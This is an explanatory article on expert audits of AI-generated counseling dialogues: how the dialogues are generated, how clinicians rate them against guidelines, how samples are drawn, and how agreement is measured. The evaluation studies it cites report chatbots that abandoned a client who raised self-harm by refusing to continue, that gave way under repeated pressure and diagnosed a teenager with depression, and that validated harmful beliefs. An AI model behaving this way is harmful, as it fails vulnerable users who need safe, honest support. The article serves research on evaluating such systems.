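# Expert audits of AI-generated counseling dialogues: rating protocols and inter-rater agreement

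## What an expert audit of generated counseling dialogues is

In an expert audit of generated counseling dialogues, people trained in psychology or counseling read a sample of the dialogues and judge whether each one meets a stated standard. A generated dialogue is a conversation between a counselor and a client written wholly or partly by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers produce these dialogues by the thousand, and few teams can pay clinicians to read them all. Instead, they often give about a hundred, chosen at random, to two or three psychologists and report the result alongside the dataset.

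### Why researchers generate the dialogues

Real counseling sessions are hard to obtain. Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, attribute this to privacy law in the United States, the European Union and China, and to the fact that clinicians did not routinely record or transcribe their sessions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2023), in *SMILE*, warn that people may avoid seeking help if their conversations could be made public. They also considered paying volunteers to act out support conversations, but this is slow and expensive, and the volunteers may not understand what it is like to live with a mental disorder. Some sessions are almost impossible to collect. Lee, Min and colleagues (2025), in *PanicToCalm*, wanted examples of counseling during a panic attack, which usually happens without warning and with no counselor present.

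Researchers can get material from around the session, such as questionnaires, case notes, published case reports and forum posts, and use a language model to turn it into dialogue. In *Note2Narr*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced 981 dialogues from counselors' notes on 224 university students. Privacy rules still apply to the source material. Vu and colleagues worked from the questionnaires of 2,090 people, 912 of them with major depression, and could not lawfully send these to an outside company, so they ran seven openly available models on their own machines.

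### How models write them

The simplest method rewrites an existing question and answer. Qiu and colleagues started from PsyQA, a public collection of Chinese forum posts about mental health with written replies, and asked ChatGPT to turn each pair into a conversation of ten or more exchanges. They first removed forum language, replacing "thread starter" with "you" and deleting offers of hugs. This produced 55,165 dialogues. Having a real post to work from made the output more varied. In a comparison of 500 dialogues per method, 44% of the pairs of neighboring tokens (words or pieces of words) were distinct in the rewritten dialogues, against 21% when ChatGPT had only a fixed instruction. *CounselTraj* (2026) describes a later, related method that expands short generated dialogues into longer ones by first planning what each turn should do.

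In a second method, one model writes both the counselor's and the client's lines. Lee and colleagues collected first-person accounts of panic attacks from social media and had a model extract the setting, the trigger and the cycle of symptoms from each. A model then wrote a session for each profile in three stages, each in a single pass. In *PsychEval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to reconstruct whole courses of therapy, six to ten sessions per client, from 369 case reports in Chinese psychology journals. This method gives the researcher control because the model writes toward a set ending, but the set ending is also a weakness. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten human, part-human and generated datasets and point out that when one author writes both speakers, a client who seems to respond to the counselor may only be following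 the plot.

The alternative is to assign roles to two models and have them talk to each other. In Vu and colleagues' pipeline, the client model receives a person's background and questionnaire answers, while the therapist model receives guidance on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts that sustain distress. They alternate for at least 15 turns, until the therapist model closes the session. Warner, LeDue and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator*, set up an interviewer and a patient in much the same way. Two-model conversations have different problems from scripts. When Gong and colleagues generated their own, the models often failed to end the conversation before the turn limit, and the client model sometimes began acting as the counselor.

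### What the data are for

Most of these datasets are training material. Qiu and colleagues trained a support chatbot on theirs, and Lee and colleagues trained a counseling model for panic attacks. Simulated clients can also give trainee psychologists practice. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* presents Client101, a chatbot client that its developers planned to try out in two psychology courses at the University of Melbourne. Pan and colleagues offer their sessions as a fixed benchmark for comparing AI counselors and as an environment in which they can train by trial and error.

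How much a defect matters depends on how the dialogue will be used. A counselor reply that fails to address a mention of suicide is embarrassing in a demonstration, but a model trained on it may learn to respond the same way to someone in danger.

### The order of quality control

Teams usually run the easiest checks first. A short program can catch format errors, and Qiu and colleagues used one to remove dialogues with missing speaker labels, a stray English sentence at the end, or fewer than five turns. Lee and colleagues removed 5.92% of their dialogues at this step, for broken formatting or utterances of more than 100 words.

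Next, the team automatically filters the dialogues by content, usually with a model judge, a language model that rates dialogues using a written rubric. *Crisp* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage in unusual detail. Its dialogues show a therapist helping someone replace a distorted negative thought with a more useful one.

| Filter used by Zhou and colleagues | Share of dialogues removed |
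|---|---|
| Unnatural, off-topic, repetitive or contradictory statements | 6.34% |
| Incoherent social dynamics | 2.54% |
| Violations of common sense | 2.15% |
| Unsafe content | about 0.02% |
| Low scores on a 16-point rubric for therapist, client and session | 11% |

The team discarded 29.8% of the starting situations by hand on safety grounds before generating any dialogues, so the tiny figure for unsafe content covers only dialogues generated from the situations they kept. After all the filters, 22,063 dialogues remained, about 78% of the original set.

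Experts review the dialogues only after the filters have been applied. Zhou and colleagues had their experts inspect 100 dialogues drawn at random from those that passed. Filtering comes first mostly because experts are expensive. Vu and colleagues attribute the small size of their own expert study, a few dozen dialogues, to the cost of qualified psychologists. Because an audit done after filtering measures only the filtered dataset, its result does not apply to the raw output of the same model or to a new batch that skips the filters.

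After an audit, researchers repair, reject or release each dialogue. *DiaCBT* (2025) kept 2,613 of 3,600 dialogue segments after manual screening and rephrased therapist questions that the model had made too simple. *CATCH* (2025) reports a narrower repair, in which researchers searched for lines overloaded with technical terms and revised them without changing the meaning.

Some studies depart from this order. In *SDARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle stigmatizing talk, two psychologists first rated 100 items, and the researchers used those ratings to choose the model judge that screened the rest. Chen and colleagues moved part of the checking into generation, where a supervising model reviews each exchange and rewrites it if necessary. They worried about clinical drift, since an unsupervised model can escalate a case of mild anxiety into suicidal thoughts.

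A sample audit, at any stage, helps a team decide whether to release the whole dataset or train on it as it is. It does very little to clean the data. If experts read 100 of 10,000 dialogues and fail ten, deleting those ten leaves 9,900 unread dialogues that presumably have the same kinds of fault at about the same rate. The audit is more useful for diagnosing those faults so the team can revise the generation prompt or the filter. If the team changes either one and runs it again, it needs to audit a fresh sample, because the old ratings apply only to the previous dataset.

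### What the raters judge

Many audits judge guideline adherence, which means whether a dialogue does what a stated therapy manual, professional code or safety protocol requires. Lee and colleagues built their sessions on Psychological First Aid, a protocol for people in acute distress. In their adaptation, the counselor has to guide the client to a safe place, steady them with breathing or grounding exercises, and encourage them to see a human counselor afterwards. A warm and fluent dialogue that explored the client's childhood during a panic attack would fail that standard. Adherence can also depend on whether the counselor carries out therapeutic actions or only announces them, which the raters in *PSY-STEP* (2026) had to judge.

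A binary rating has two possible values, here pass or fail. Many teams use scales instead. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025), two psychology experts scored 100 random dialogues per dataset from 1 to 5. A binary rating doesn't record degrees of quality as a scale does, but it makes the rater decide whether the dialogue is acceptable, which is closer to the decision the team has to make.

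The pass rate is the share of rated dialogues that the raters judge to meet the guideline. Prevalence is how common a rating or defect is among the dialogues. In audits of filtered data, passes tend to be very common. Ratings can be similarly lopsided in neighboring fields. On two of the quality measures in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), over 90% of the medical conversations got the top score. Such lopsided ratings cause serious problems for agreement statistics.

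Readers most often confuse agreement with validity. Raters agree when they give the same dialogue the same rating. Their ratings are valid when the dialogues they pass meet the guideline and the ones they fail do not. Two psychologists with the same training can agree perfectly and both be wrong because they miss the same problems.

In a study by Vu and colleagues, a human expert and four language models scored the same 35 dialogues on nine therapeutic skills, for a maximum of 18 points. The models' scores correlated with one another at between 0.40 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the two reported correlations with the expert were 0.40 and 0.41. The average scores differed more. For dialogues written by Nemotron, one of the seven generating models, the panel of model judges gave a mean of 16.75 and the expert gave 13.3. The expert's scores are not the truth either, so the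 gap does not show who was right, but someone who saw only the panel's scores would not have known there was a disagreement.

### An invented example

Suppose a team has generated 10,000 counseling dialogues and wants to release them. It draws 100 at random and gives all 100 to two psychologists, A and B, who work separately and rate each dialogue pass or fail against a written guideline. Their ratings come out like this:

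| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both pass 85 dialogues and both fail 5. Each of them also fails 5 that the other passes.

The share of dialogues that count as acceptable depends on the rule for combining the two psychologists' ratings. Each psychologist passed 90% of the dialogues, but the acceptable share is 85% if a dialogue needs both passes and 95% if it needs only one. Across the full 10,000 dialogues, the strict rule implies about 1,500 unacceptable dialogues and the lenient rule about 500. A different random sample of 100 dialogues would have given somewhat different counts, so each figure needs a margin of error.

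The psychologists gave the same rating to 90 of the 100 dialogues, an observed agreement of 90%. Two people who each passed nine dialogues in ten without reading them would also agree most of the time, and statistics such as Cohen's kappa account for this chance agreement. Agreement was lower on fails, as the psychologists agreed on only 5 of the 15 dialogues that at least one of them failed.

The table does not show faults that both psychologists missed. Some of the 85 dialogues they both passed may contain such faults, and some faults cannot be seen in a single dialogue. Gong and colleagues found that 67% of the human peer-support conversations in their comparison ended with the help-seeker in a positive mood, against 84% and 88% in two of the generated datasets. A rater who reads one dialogue with a happy ending has no reason to fail it for that, because the excess of happy endings appears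 only in a count across the whole set.

Missing content is just as hard to detect by reading a sample. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their published case reports underrepresent acute suicidality, and a psychologist could pass every session in a dataset like that without learning how its counselor handles a client who is about to attempt suicide. Auditing 100 of 10,000 dialogues also leaves 9,900 unread. If ten of the 10,000 contained dangerous advice, the sample would most likely include none of them.

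## Writing the yes-or-no questions and preparing the raters

In the invented example, psychologists A and B rated each dialogue "against a written guideline", but that description leaves out most of the work. Professional bodies write guidelines for practitioners, who can use years of training to interpret an instruction such as "avoid harm". Raters need much narrower questions, or A may fail a dialogue for a missing crisis referral while B, thinking about empathy, passes it.

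### From guideline to question

Therapy manuals are the obvious source for questions about technique, such as whether a CBT counselor helps the client test a distressing thought. Professional codes cover conduct, such as discrimination or working beyond one's competence, and crisis protocols cover clients who may be in danger. A dataset that includes clients in crisis will probably need questions from all three.

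The team then identifies behaviors that a reader can see in a transcript. For *K-Bench*, a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a ten-person panel that included clinicians, former patients, researchers and AI developers. The panel read guidance from four professional bodies and listed observable behaviors for each area of competence. It kept a question only after trying it on example transcripts and agreeing that raters could answer it.

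Some guidelines convert almost directly into yes-or-no questions. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (Smitmanis Lyle, Björkdahl and colleagues, 2026) concerns a Stockholm scheme that lets psychiatric patients admit themselves to a ward. The regional guideline already listed what staff must record, so the researchers could turn each requirement into a question, such as whether the record contains an assessment of suicide risk at discharge. Ethics codes are harder to convert. For example, the American Psychological Association (APA) expects psychologists to base their judgments on scientific and professional knowledge, but no rater can observe this in a dialogue.

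A crisis protocol might require the counselor to respond to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts by asking about immediate danger. The team then has to decide what counts as a disclosure, what counts as asking about danger, and how soon the counselor must ask. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) made similar decisions over 11 rounds of review with clinicians for *SAFE-Teen*, a test of chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. They use one criterion for explicit suicidal statements and another for indirect warning signs. In the clinical guidance they used, danger depends on intent, access to means, recent actions or injuries, and available support. To earn a full pass when a teenager is in immediate danger, the chatbot must point to a crisis line or emergency services in its next reply, not several messages later.

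The question might then read: "When the client first says they are thinking about suicide, does the counselor's next reply ask whether they intend to act, have the means, or have already hurt themselves?" A reply that asks about any one of these passes.

| Counselor's next reply | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks her for saying so and asks whether she is thinking of acting on it tonight | Pass | Asks about present intent |
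| Says this sounds exhausting and suggests keeping a diary | Fail | Asks nothing about danger |
| Gives the number of a crisis line and changes the subject | Fail | Refers her without asking; a separate question covers referral |
| Asks how long she has felt low, and raises her safety four replies later | Fail | Asks too late |

The last two rows are the most useful to a rater because two competent psychologists could easily disagree about them. A team whose protocol accepts a referral on its own would pass the third reply. The team needs to decide before rating starts whether a referral alone is enough.

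The pass rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. *A Benchmark for Understanding Dialogue Safety in Mental Health Support* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a separate project from *SMILE*, counted a model's reply as unsafe if it had little or no positive effect on the person seeking help. By that definition, 54% of the study's 7,935 replies were unsafe, mostly because they avoided or ignored the person's problem. Only 19 replies contained toxic language, so more than 99% would have passed if that had been the only test.

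### Ethical violations as a source of criteria

Guidelines describe good practice, but a team also needs to know how language models tend to go wrong. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, spent 18 months observing seven peer counselors as they wrote prompts to make language models conduct CBT sessions. The peer counselors tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss the models' behavior. The researchers also simulated 27 sessions from public transcripts by giving a model the conversation up to one of the client's messages and having it write the counselor's reply. Three licensed psychologists independently evaluated the simulated sessions.

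The researchers developed 41 codes from the comments on all 137 sessions, merged them into 15 violations under five themes, and mapped these to professional standards, chiefly the APA's. In one session, the client talked about rejection and self-harm, and the model refused to continue. A psychologist objected that the model should have compassionately offered a crisis line and explained the limits of its training, as the APA's competence standard implies.

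Some of the 15 violations convert into audit questions more easily than others:

| Violation in Iftikhar and colleagues | Possible question (yes = pass) | Can a rater answer it from one dialogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | When the client raises self-harm, does the counselor stay engaged or hand over to a specific source of help? | Yes |
| Validating unhealthy beliefs | Does the counselor avoid endorsing the client's harmful beliefs about themselves? | Yes, with clinical training |
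| Conversational imbalance | Does the client have room to respond and reflect? | Yes, and a program could count the words |
| Gender bias | None | No, this takes matched dialogues that differ only in gender |
| Knowledge gaps | None | No, this concerns which chatbot users can spot a bad answer |

The psychologists regarded "I understand" as deceptive when it came from a model, which has no experience of its own to draw on. Whether to make that a criterion depends on the intended use. A team building training data for a chatbot might adopt it, but in a generated dialogue that portrays a human counselor, the same phrase is ordinary good practice. The study was qualitative and used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3, so it offers a list of things to look for but no estimate of how often they occur.

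### One verdict or a checklist

A single overall verdict is quick, and it lets an experienced clinician consider things that nobody thought to list. However, each rater decides privately how much each fault matters, so if one rater passes a dialogue and another fails it, the ratings alone don't show what they disagreed about.

Raters tend to be more consistent when they answer a checklist. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI answers to executives' decision problems, different evaluators' checklist results correlated at 0.52 and their rubric scores at only 0.29. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a bigger effect among model judges, whose scores correlated at 0.35 when they rated general qualities and 0.82 when they used a checklist fixed in advance. The closest evidence from mental health comes from *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues turned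 its rubric into a sequence of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and found that clinicians rated more consistently as a result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes the same approach on a much larger scale in HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria.

Checklists can miss things that experts care about. The evaluators in *EuroExec* also ranked the answers by preference, and their rankings agreed more closely with their rubric scores than with their checklist results. Counseling checklists, for example, are likely to miss flexibility. The practitioners in Iftikhar and colleagues' study criticized sessions that closely followed CBT procedure but gave every client the same generic advice, and a checklist of CBT steps would probably pass those sessions.

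A team can have raters complete the checklist and then give one overall pass or fail, with a short reason whenever the two differ. This takes time. Raters in the Stockholm study needed about four minutes for 15 questions and five and a half for another eight, and they were reading standardized records much shorter than a counseling session.

### Rating a turn or a session

Raters can judge one counselor reply at a time or the whole conversation. Rating single replies shows exactly where a fault lies, but the rater still needs to see what came before. The annotation tool in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusions and distress, therefore displays the full conversation and highlights the exchange to be rated.

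Some faults appear only over several turns. Belli and colleagues note that a reply can be harmless once but harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk. In one of Mock and colleagues' conversations, a simulated teenager kept asking for a diagnosis after the chatbot first refused, and by the seventh message the chatbot had told them they had depression. In another version, the teenager accepted the first refusal and the chatbot gave no diagnosis. A rater who saw only the early refusal would have passed both versions, so Mock and colleagues scored the whole conversation and kept the worst result for each criterion.

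A pass rate counts dialogues, so someone has to judge each session as a whole. However, raters judging whole sessions may overlook a single bad line, and a bare "fail" gives the team little help in fixing the generator. Mock and colleagues had their clinicians cite the turns behind each rating, which solves most of the second problem. Different raters can also judge single replies and whole sessions. In *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) had 40 laypeople rate single replies for coherence and safety, while counseling experts judged complete sessions.

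### Passes, scores and rankings

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that 24 used five-point scales and two used checklists alone. Some of those studies reported that raters had trouble telling adjacent scores apart. K-Bench's clinicians had similar difficulty rating severity. When they rated risk as none, low, high or imminent, pairs of clinicians agreed 75.3% of the time, and only 65.7% for suicide risk. They agreed 89.4% of the time on questions about the chatbot's conduct, which mostly had the answers yes, partly and no. Severity is probably harder to judge in any format, so the number of options explains only part of that gap.

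An average score can also hide the failures an audit is meant to find. A mean of 4.2 across 100 dialogues could come from 80 that score 5 and 20 that score 1, or from a set with no bad dialogues, where 80 score 4 and 20 score 5.

A binary rating avoids this but records less detail, and the result depends heavily on where the team draws the line between pass and fail. Mock and colleagues rated most criteria as pass, partial or fail, and tested chatbots with and without a prompt saying that the user was a teenager. On the criterion about emotional dependence, the prompt cut failures from 54% to 15%, while partial ratings rose from 42% to 67%. Counting partial ratings as failures would make the drop much smaller, from 96% to 82%. Their clinicians also found the partial category hard to apply, so keeping it has drawbacks too. A team that wants binary ratings should give raters several borderline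 examples and say whether each one passes or fails.

Rankings are useful for other purposes, such as choosing between two generation prompts. They cannot show that a dialogue is acceptable, because the best of five dangerous dialogues still ranks first. Agreement on rankings also needs careful interpretation. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), a study of AI health advice, counts two raters as agreeing if they rank an answer within one place of each other. With five answers, two people ranking at random would meet that standard 52% of the time.

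### When a question does not apply or a rater is unsure

Suppose that clients mention suicide in eight of 100 dialogues, and that the counselor asks about immediate danger in six of the eight. The pass rate on that question is 75%, but it rises to 98% if the team records the other 92 dialogues as passes. Vowels and colleagues and Belli and colleagues both avoid this by leaving inapplicable cases out of the denominator, and Belli and colleagues report the share of such cases separately.

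Raters can disagree about whether a question applies, and Mock and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among their clinicians was of this kind. Some agreement figures, including K-Bench's, omit these disagreements because they leave out any pair of ratings in which either rater chose "not applicable". For example, if one rater fails a counselor for ignoring a hint of suicide and another chooses "not applicable" because they saw no hint, the pair is excluded. It is safer to ask whether the client disclosed suicidal thoughts as a separate yes-or-no question and to report agreement on that too.

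A "not applicable" option can also let raters excuse an omission. Vowels and colleagues used it when a conversation reached its turn limit before the chatbot got to safety planning. This avoids penalizing the chatbot for the limit but leaves its safety planning untested. A generated dialogue in a dataset is already complete, so it should fail if the protocol requires a safety plan and the session closes without one.

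A rater may be unsure because the transcript contains too little information or because the question is unclear. K-Bench's form has a separate item for whether the transcript gave enough information to assess risk. In a binary audit, the simplest approach is to require a pass or fail every time and let raters flag answers they doubt. Leaving out the doubtful dialogues would usually inflate the pass rate. With 80 passes, 10 fails and 10 unsure, the pass rate is 89% if the team drops the unsure cases and 80% if it counts them as fails.

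### Critical failures

A dialogue that meets 19 of 20 criteria scores 95%, even if the unmet criterion is the question about suicide. Smitmanis Lyle and colleagues refused to calculate a combined score for this reason. In the inpatient care part of their checklist, staff met each requirement in 62% to 85% of records, but only seven of 27 records (26%) met every requirement that applied. Averages also hid low scores in K-Bench, where the lowest overall score of any chatbot setup was 81 out of 100, but the lowest score on handling risk was 52.

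Belli and colleagues put the most critical questions first. Once a chatbot fails one, nothing it does later can raise its rating for that area of safety. A dataset audit can use a simpler rule, under which a dialogue fails overall if it fails any critical question. The team needs to choose the critical questions before seeing the ratings and keep the list short. If dialogues passed each of ten critical questions 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, only about 60% would pass all ten.

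### Whether the raters need to be experts

*Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023) compared nine experts in motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out clients' own reasons for change, with nine laypeople. Both groups rated reflections, which are short replies that tell the client what the counselor has understood. Therapists had written some and language models the rest, and the raters did not know which were which. For each reflection, the raters answered yes or no to whether it was coherent and fitted the conversation. If they answered no, they chose from five kinds of error, such as contradicting the dialogue, going off topic or "parroting" the client. All the raters had read a tutorial with examples of each error. Three experts and three laypeople rated each reflection.

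Laypeople's and experts' ratings correlated at 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2, an early and weak model, and at 0.44 for the more fluent GPT-3. Much of the disagreement on GPT-3 came from parroting, which accounted for 19% of laypeople's ratings and 7% of experts'. A reflection is meant to summarize what the client said, so an expert could see good technique where a layperson heard mindless repetition. Laypeople can therefore help check whether generated dialogues make sense, but they are a poor choice for questions where good practice looks odd to an outsider. The study covered only coherence, which is a much easier standard to meet than following a therapy manual.

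Raters in both groups agreed more readily that something was wrong than on what it was. Error categories are still worth collecting because they help a team revise its prompts, but the pass rate should be based on the yes-or-no answer. Agreeing on that answer also became harder as the models improved. When at least one of the three experts called a reflection incoherent, a majority did so 75% of the time for GPT-2 and 25% of the time for GPT-3. Part of that drop is expected when failures become rare, but it also means that a lone "fail" on a fluent dialogue is worth checking again.

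### Choosing and training the raters

The qualifications raters need depend on the question. In the Stockholm study, eight raters, including a medical secretary and a patient representative, worked from written instructions without training and reached 90% to 100% agreement on each item. They only had to check whether a record contained certain information. Judging whether a counselor reinforced a harmful belief takes clinical training, ideally in the therapy the dialogue portrays. But clinical training does not suit raters to every question. Yang and colleagues criticize studies in which clinicians judged how understandable an answer would be to patients.

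Recruitment can be demanding. Mock and colleagues advertised for licensed clinicians who had treated adolescents, received more than 100 applications, interviewed 19 people, and hired seven after a paid trial. Five more joined through earlier collaborations. Vowels and colleagues used six raters, both trainees and qualified practitioners, with the equivalent of at least two years' experience.

Measuring agreement requires at least two raters per dialogue. With three, a yes-or-no question always has a majority answer, but one with more options may not. Mock and colleagues gave three clinicians four options (does not apply, met, partly met and missed), and in 46 of 658 cases each clinician chose a different one.

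Before the ratings begin, everyone should rate the same practice dialogues and compare results. K-Bench's six raters and two of its researchers rated five training transcripts. The researchers then went through the disagreements with each rater individually, and the panel that had written the questions discussed whatever was still unclear. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication* (2026), a study of dental advice, two specialists practiced on 20 items that the researchers kept out of the final analysis. Excluding practice items matters because people who have just discussed an item will naturally agree about it. If practice leads the team to reword a question, raters should practice again with the new wording.

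### Independence, blinding and drift

Raters should work alone, without seeing one another's answers. K-Bench's software showed clinicians only their own assignments, required an answer to every visible question, and locked each form on submission. Automated ratings should also stay hidden. The clinicians in Mock and colleagues' study recorded their own judgments before seeing the model judge's.

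Blinding to source means that raters don't know which model, or whether a person, wrote the dialogue. It matters most when an audit compares several generators or mixes generated dialogues with real ones, but it is rarely perfect. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (2026) describes a study whose researchers hid the models' names until scoring was complete, though they acknowledge that some models have a recognizable style. When every dialogue in an audit is generated, raters usually know this. The team can still withhold the model's name and the results of earlier filters, since a rater who knows that a dialogue has passed three checks may read it less suspiciously.

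Raters' standards can also shift during the work, which researchers call drift. In Wu and colleagues' study, for example, the same 15 human reflections appeared first among GPT-2's and later among GPT-3's. Laypeople called the human reflections coherent 84% of the time in the first setting and 60% in the second. The experts' figure fell from 82% to 73%, a change small enough to be due to chance. A real therapist's hesitations may have looked like errors next to GPT-3's polished sentences.

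Random ordering prevents drift from affecting one part of the dataset more than another. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* (2026) combined it with an opening practice block and scheduled breaks. To detect drift, a team can repeat a few early dialogues near the end and check whether raters give the same answers. It also helps to look at each rater separately. In the Stockholm study, most of the disagreement on the weakest items came from one rater.

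### Disagreement, discussion and adjudication

Qiu and colleagues' safety benchmark is an early example of checking raters throughout a project. Three annotators, each with a year of counseling experience, sorted about 8,000 model replies into one safe and seven unsafe categories, which the researchers based partly on the APA's ethics code. After every 200 replies, the researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. If kappa fell below 0.4, the annotators reviewed their labels independently and then discussed their differences before continuing. The average kappa was 0.52.

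Regular checks like these catch problems before raters have repeated them thousands of times, but they also make the final average harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues leave it unclear whether the average uses labels from before or after the reviews. The annotators also talked between rounds, so by the later rounds they knew of earlier rulings that a newcomer with only the written definitions would not.

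Agreement between raters working independently indicates how consistently the written questions lead different people to the same answer, whereas agreement after discussion mostly reflects how the raters settled their differences. In the invented audit, A and B disagreed about ten of the 100 dialogues. If they discuss all ten until they agree, their agreement rises to 100%, but this is no evidence that two other psychologists would reach the same verdicts. The pass rate could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how they settle the ten. If B defers to A each time because A is more senior, the pass rate will be 90% and the consensus verdicts will be A's own.

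Discussion is still worthwhile because one rater may have missed a line that the other can point to, and the corrected rating will be better than the original. Settling a disputed rating, by discussion or by bringing in another rater, is usually called adjudication. The team should calculate agreement before adjudicating, and store the adjudicated rating alongside the original ones. K-Bench follows this pattern. For each item, the researchers took the clinicians' most common answer, reviewed ties and discrepancies against the transcript, and kept both the individual ratings and a history of every consensus decision.

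Studies differ in how many disagreements they send to an adjudicator. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), two raters gave different scores to 125 of 360 answers. A third rater decided only the 18 with the largest gaps, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the rest. A yes and a no can't be usefully averaged, so an audit with yes-or-no questions needs a rule for resolving every disagreement. For critical questions, the cautious choice is to let a single "fail" stand unless the adjudicator can explain why it was mistaken.

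Reviewers' original ratings are easy to lose. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model* (2026) describes two experiments on dietary advice for people with kidney stones. In one, the researchers still had each reviewer's safety ratings and could report 99.4% agreement. In the other, their exported file contained only the final consensus, in which 25 of the standard model's 30 answers were safe. The file had no record of how many of those verdicts the reviewers had reached independently.

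## Drawing the sample and stating the pass rate

A pass rate from 100 dialogues is an estimate of the pass rate among the thousands that nobody read. The estimate is fair only if the 100 were drawn at random. Even then it has a margin of error, which the team should report alongside the pass rate.

### Drawing at random from a fixed dataset

The team should finish all filtering and repairs before it draws the sample, and not change the file afterward. It numbers the dialogues, has a program pick 100 at random, and records the file version, the random seed and the numbers drawn, so that anyone with the dataset can repeat the draw. Taking the first 100 dialogues instead could give an unrepresentative sample, because files are often sorted by topic or by generating model.

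Hand-picked dialogues can show what kinds of fault exist but not how common they are. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) annotates generated sessions of prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy, to illustrate typical departures from the protocol, and does not treat the annotations as measurements. A sample can also be chosen for a good reason and still not be random. To compare their dataset fairly with three others, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Graph2Counsel*, took 100 of their own client problems and used a program to find the most similar client in each of the other datasets. This keeps a dataset from scoring better because its clients have easier problems. But the matched sessions from CACTUS, a dataset of 31,577 sessions, were chosen because their clients resemble Mandal and colleagues' clients, so a pass rate among them would not apply to CACTUS as a whole.

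A sample drawn before filtering has a similar flaw. Of 100 segments drawn at random from the raw version of *DiaCBT*, about 27 would not be in the final dataset.

Replacing bad items is an easier mistake to make. Suppose 85 of the 100 dialogues pass, ten fail, and five break off in the middle. The team then swaps those five for new ones. If the replacements pass as often as the other complete dialogues, the pass rate rises from 85% to about 89%, although the dataset still contains as many broken dialogues as before. A dialogue that is too garbled to rate should count as a fail.

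### Sampling by topic, risk level and generating model

A simple random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 500 of the 10,000 dialogues in the running example involve a client in crisis, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them, too few to say much about how the counselor handles a crisis. In stratified sampling, the team divides the dataset into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Topic, risk level and generating model are useful ways to divide a counseling dataset, since a fault may be concentrated in one topic or come from one model.

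Suppose the team reads 50 crisis dialogues and 50 others, and that 35 of the first group and 46 of the second pass. Adding these up gives 81%, which is wrong for the dataset because crisis dialogues make up half of the sample but only 5% of the whole. To recover the overall rate, the team multiplies each stratum's pass rate by its share of the dataset:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 92% = 90.9%

The team now knows much more about crisis dialogues but slightly less about the dataset overall, because the weighted pass rate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 62. This is usually worthwhile when the rare group is also the dangerous one.

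The labels that define the strata can come from the generation prompts or from an automatic tag. They need not be perfect, as long as every dialogue belongs to exactly one stratum and the team knows how many dialogues each stratum contains. A crisis dialogue that the tag misses ends up in the other stratum, where it can still be drawn.

The expert sample in *KMI* (2025), a set of 1,000 generated Korean motivational interviewing dialogues, did not match the dataset's topic proportions. The sample of 100 included 14 to 16 dialogues from each of seven topics, although the topics range in size from 50 to 200 dialogues. Addiction and family problems together make up 10% of the dataset but 28% of the sample, so an unweighted average would give them nearly three times the weight they have in the dataset.

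The same researchers also asked experts to check the labels on the counselor's utterances, such as "open question" or "advise". They sampled 30 utterances per label and reported an average accuracy of 96.0%, counting every label equally. But the dataset has 2,305 utterances labeled "open question", where the whole sample was correct, and only 87 labeled "give information", where 90% of the sample was correct. Weighting each label by its frequency raises the average to about 97.6%. The difference is small because accuracy was at least 90% for every label.

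Each stratum also needs enough dialogues to support its own pass rate. If all 14 dialogues on a topic passed, the true rate could still be as low as 78%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software for small AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Turning two ratings into one result

The strict rule gives 85 passes in the running example and the lenient rule gives 95, and neither is more correct. The strict rule suits critical questions, and the lenient rule is easier to defend for matters of taste, such as whether a reply sounds natural.

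The strict and lenient pass rates both depend on the number of raters. Adding a third psychologist can only lower the strict rate, by failing a dialogue that the first two passed, and can only raise the lenient one. An audit that requires unanimity will therefore tend to have a lower pass rate with three raters than with two, even on the same dialogues. A majority vote among three is less sensitive to the number of raters, but it allows two raters to outvote one who noticed that the counselor ignored a suicidal client.

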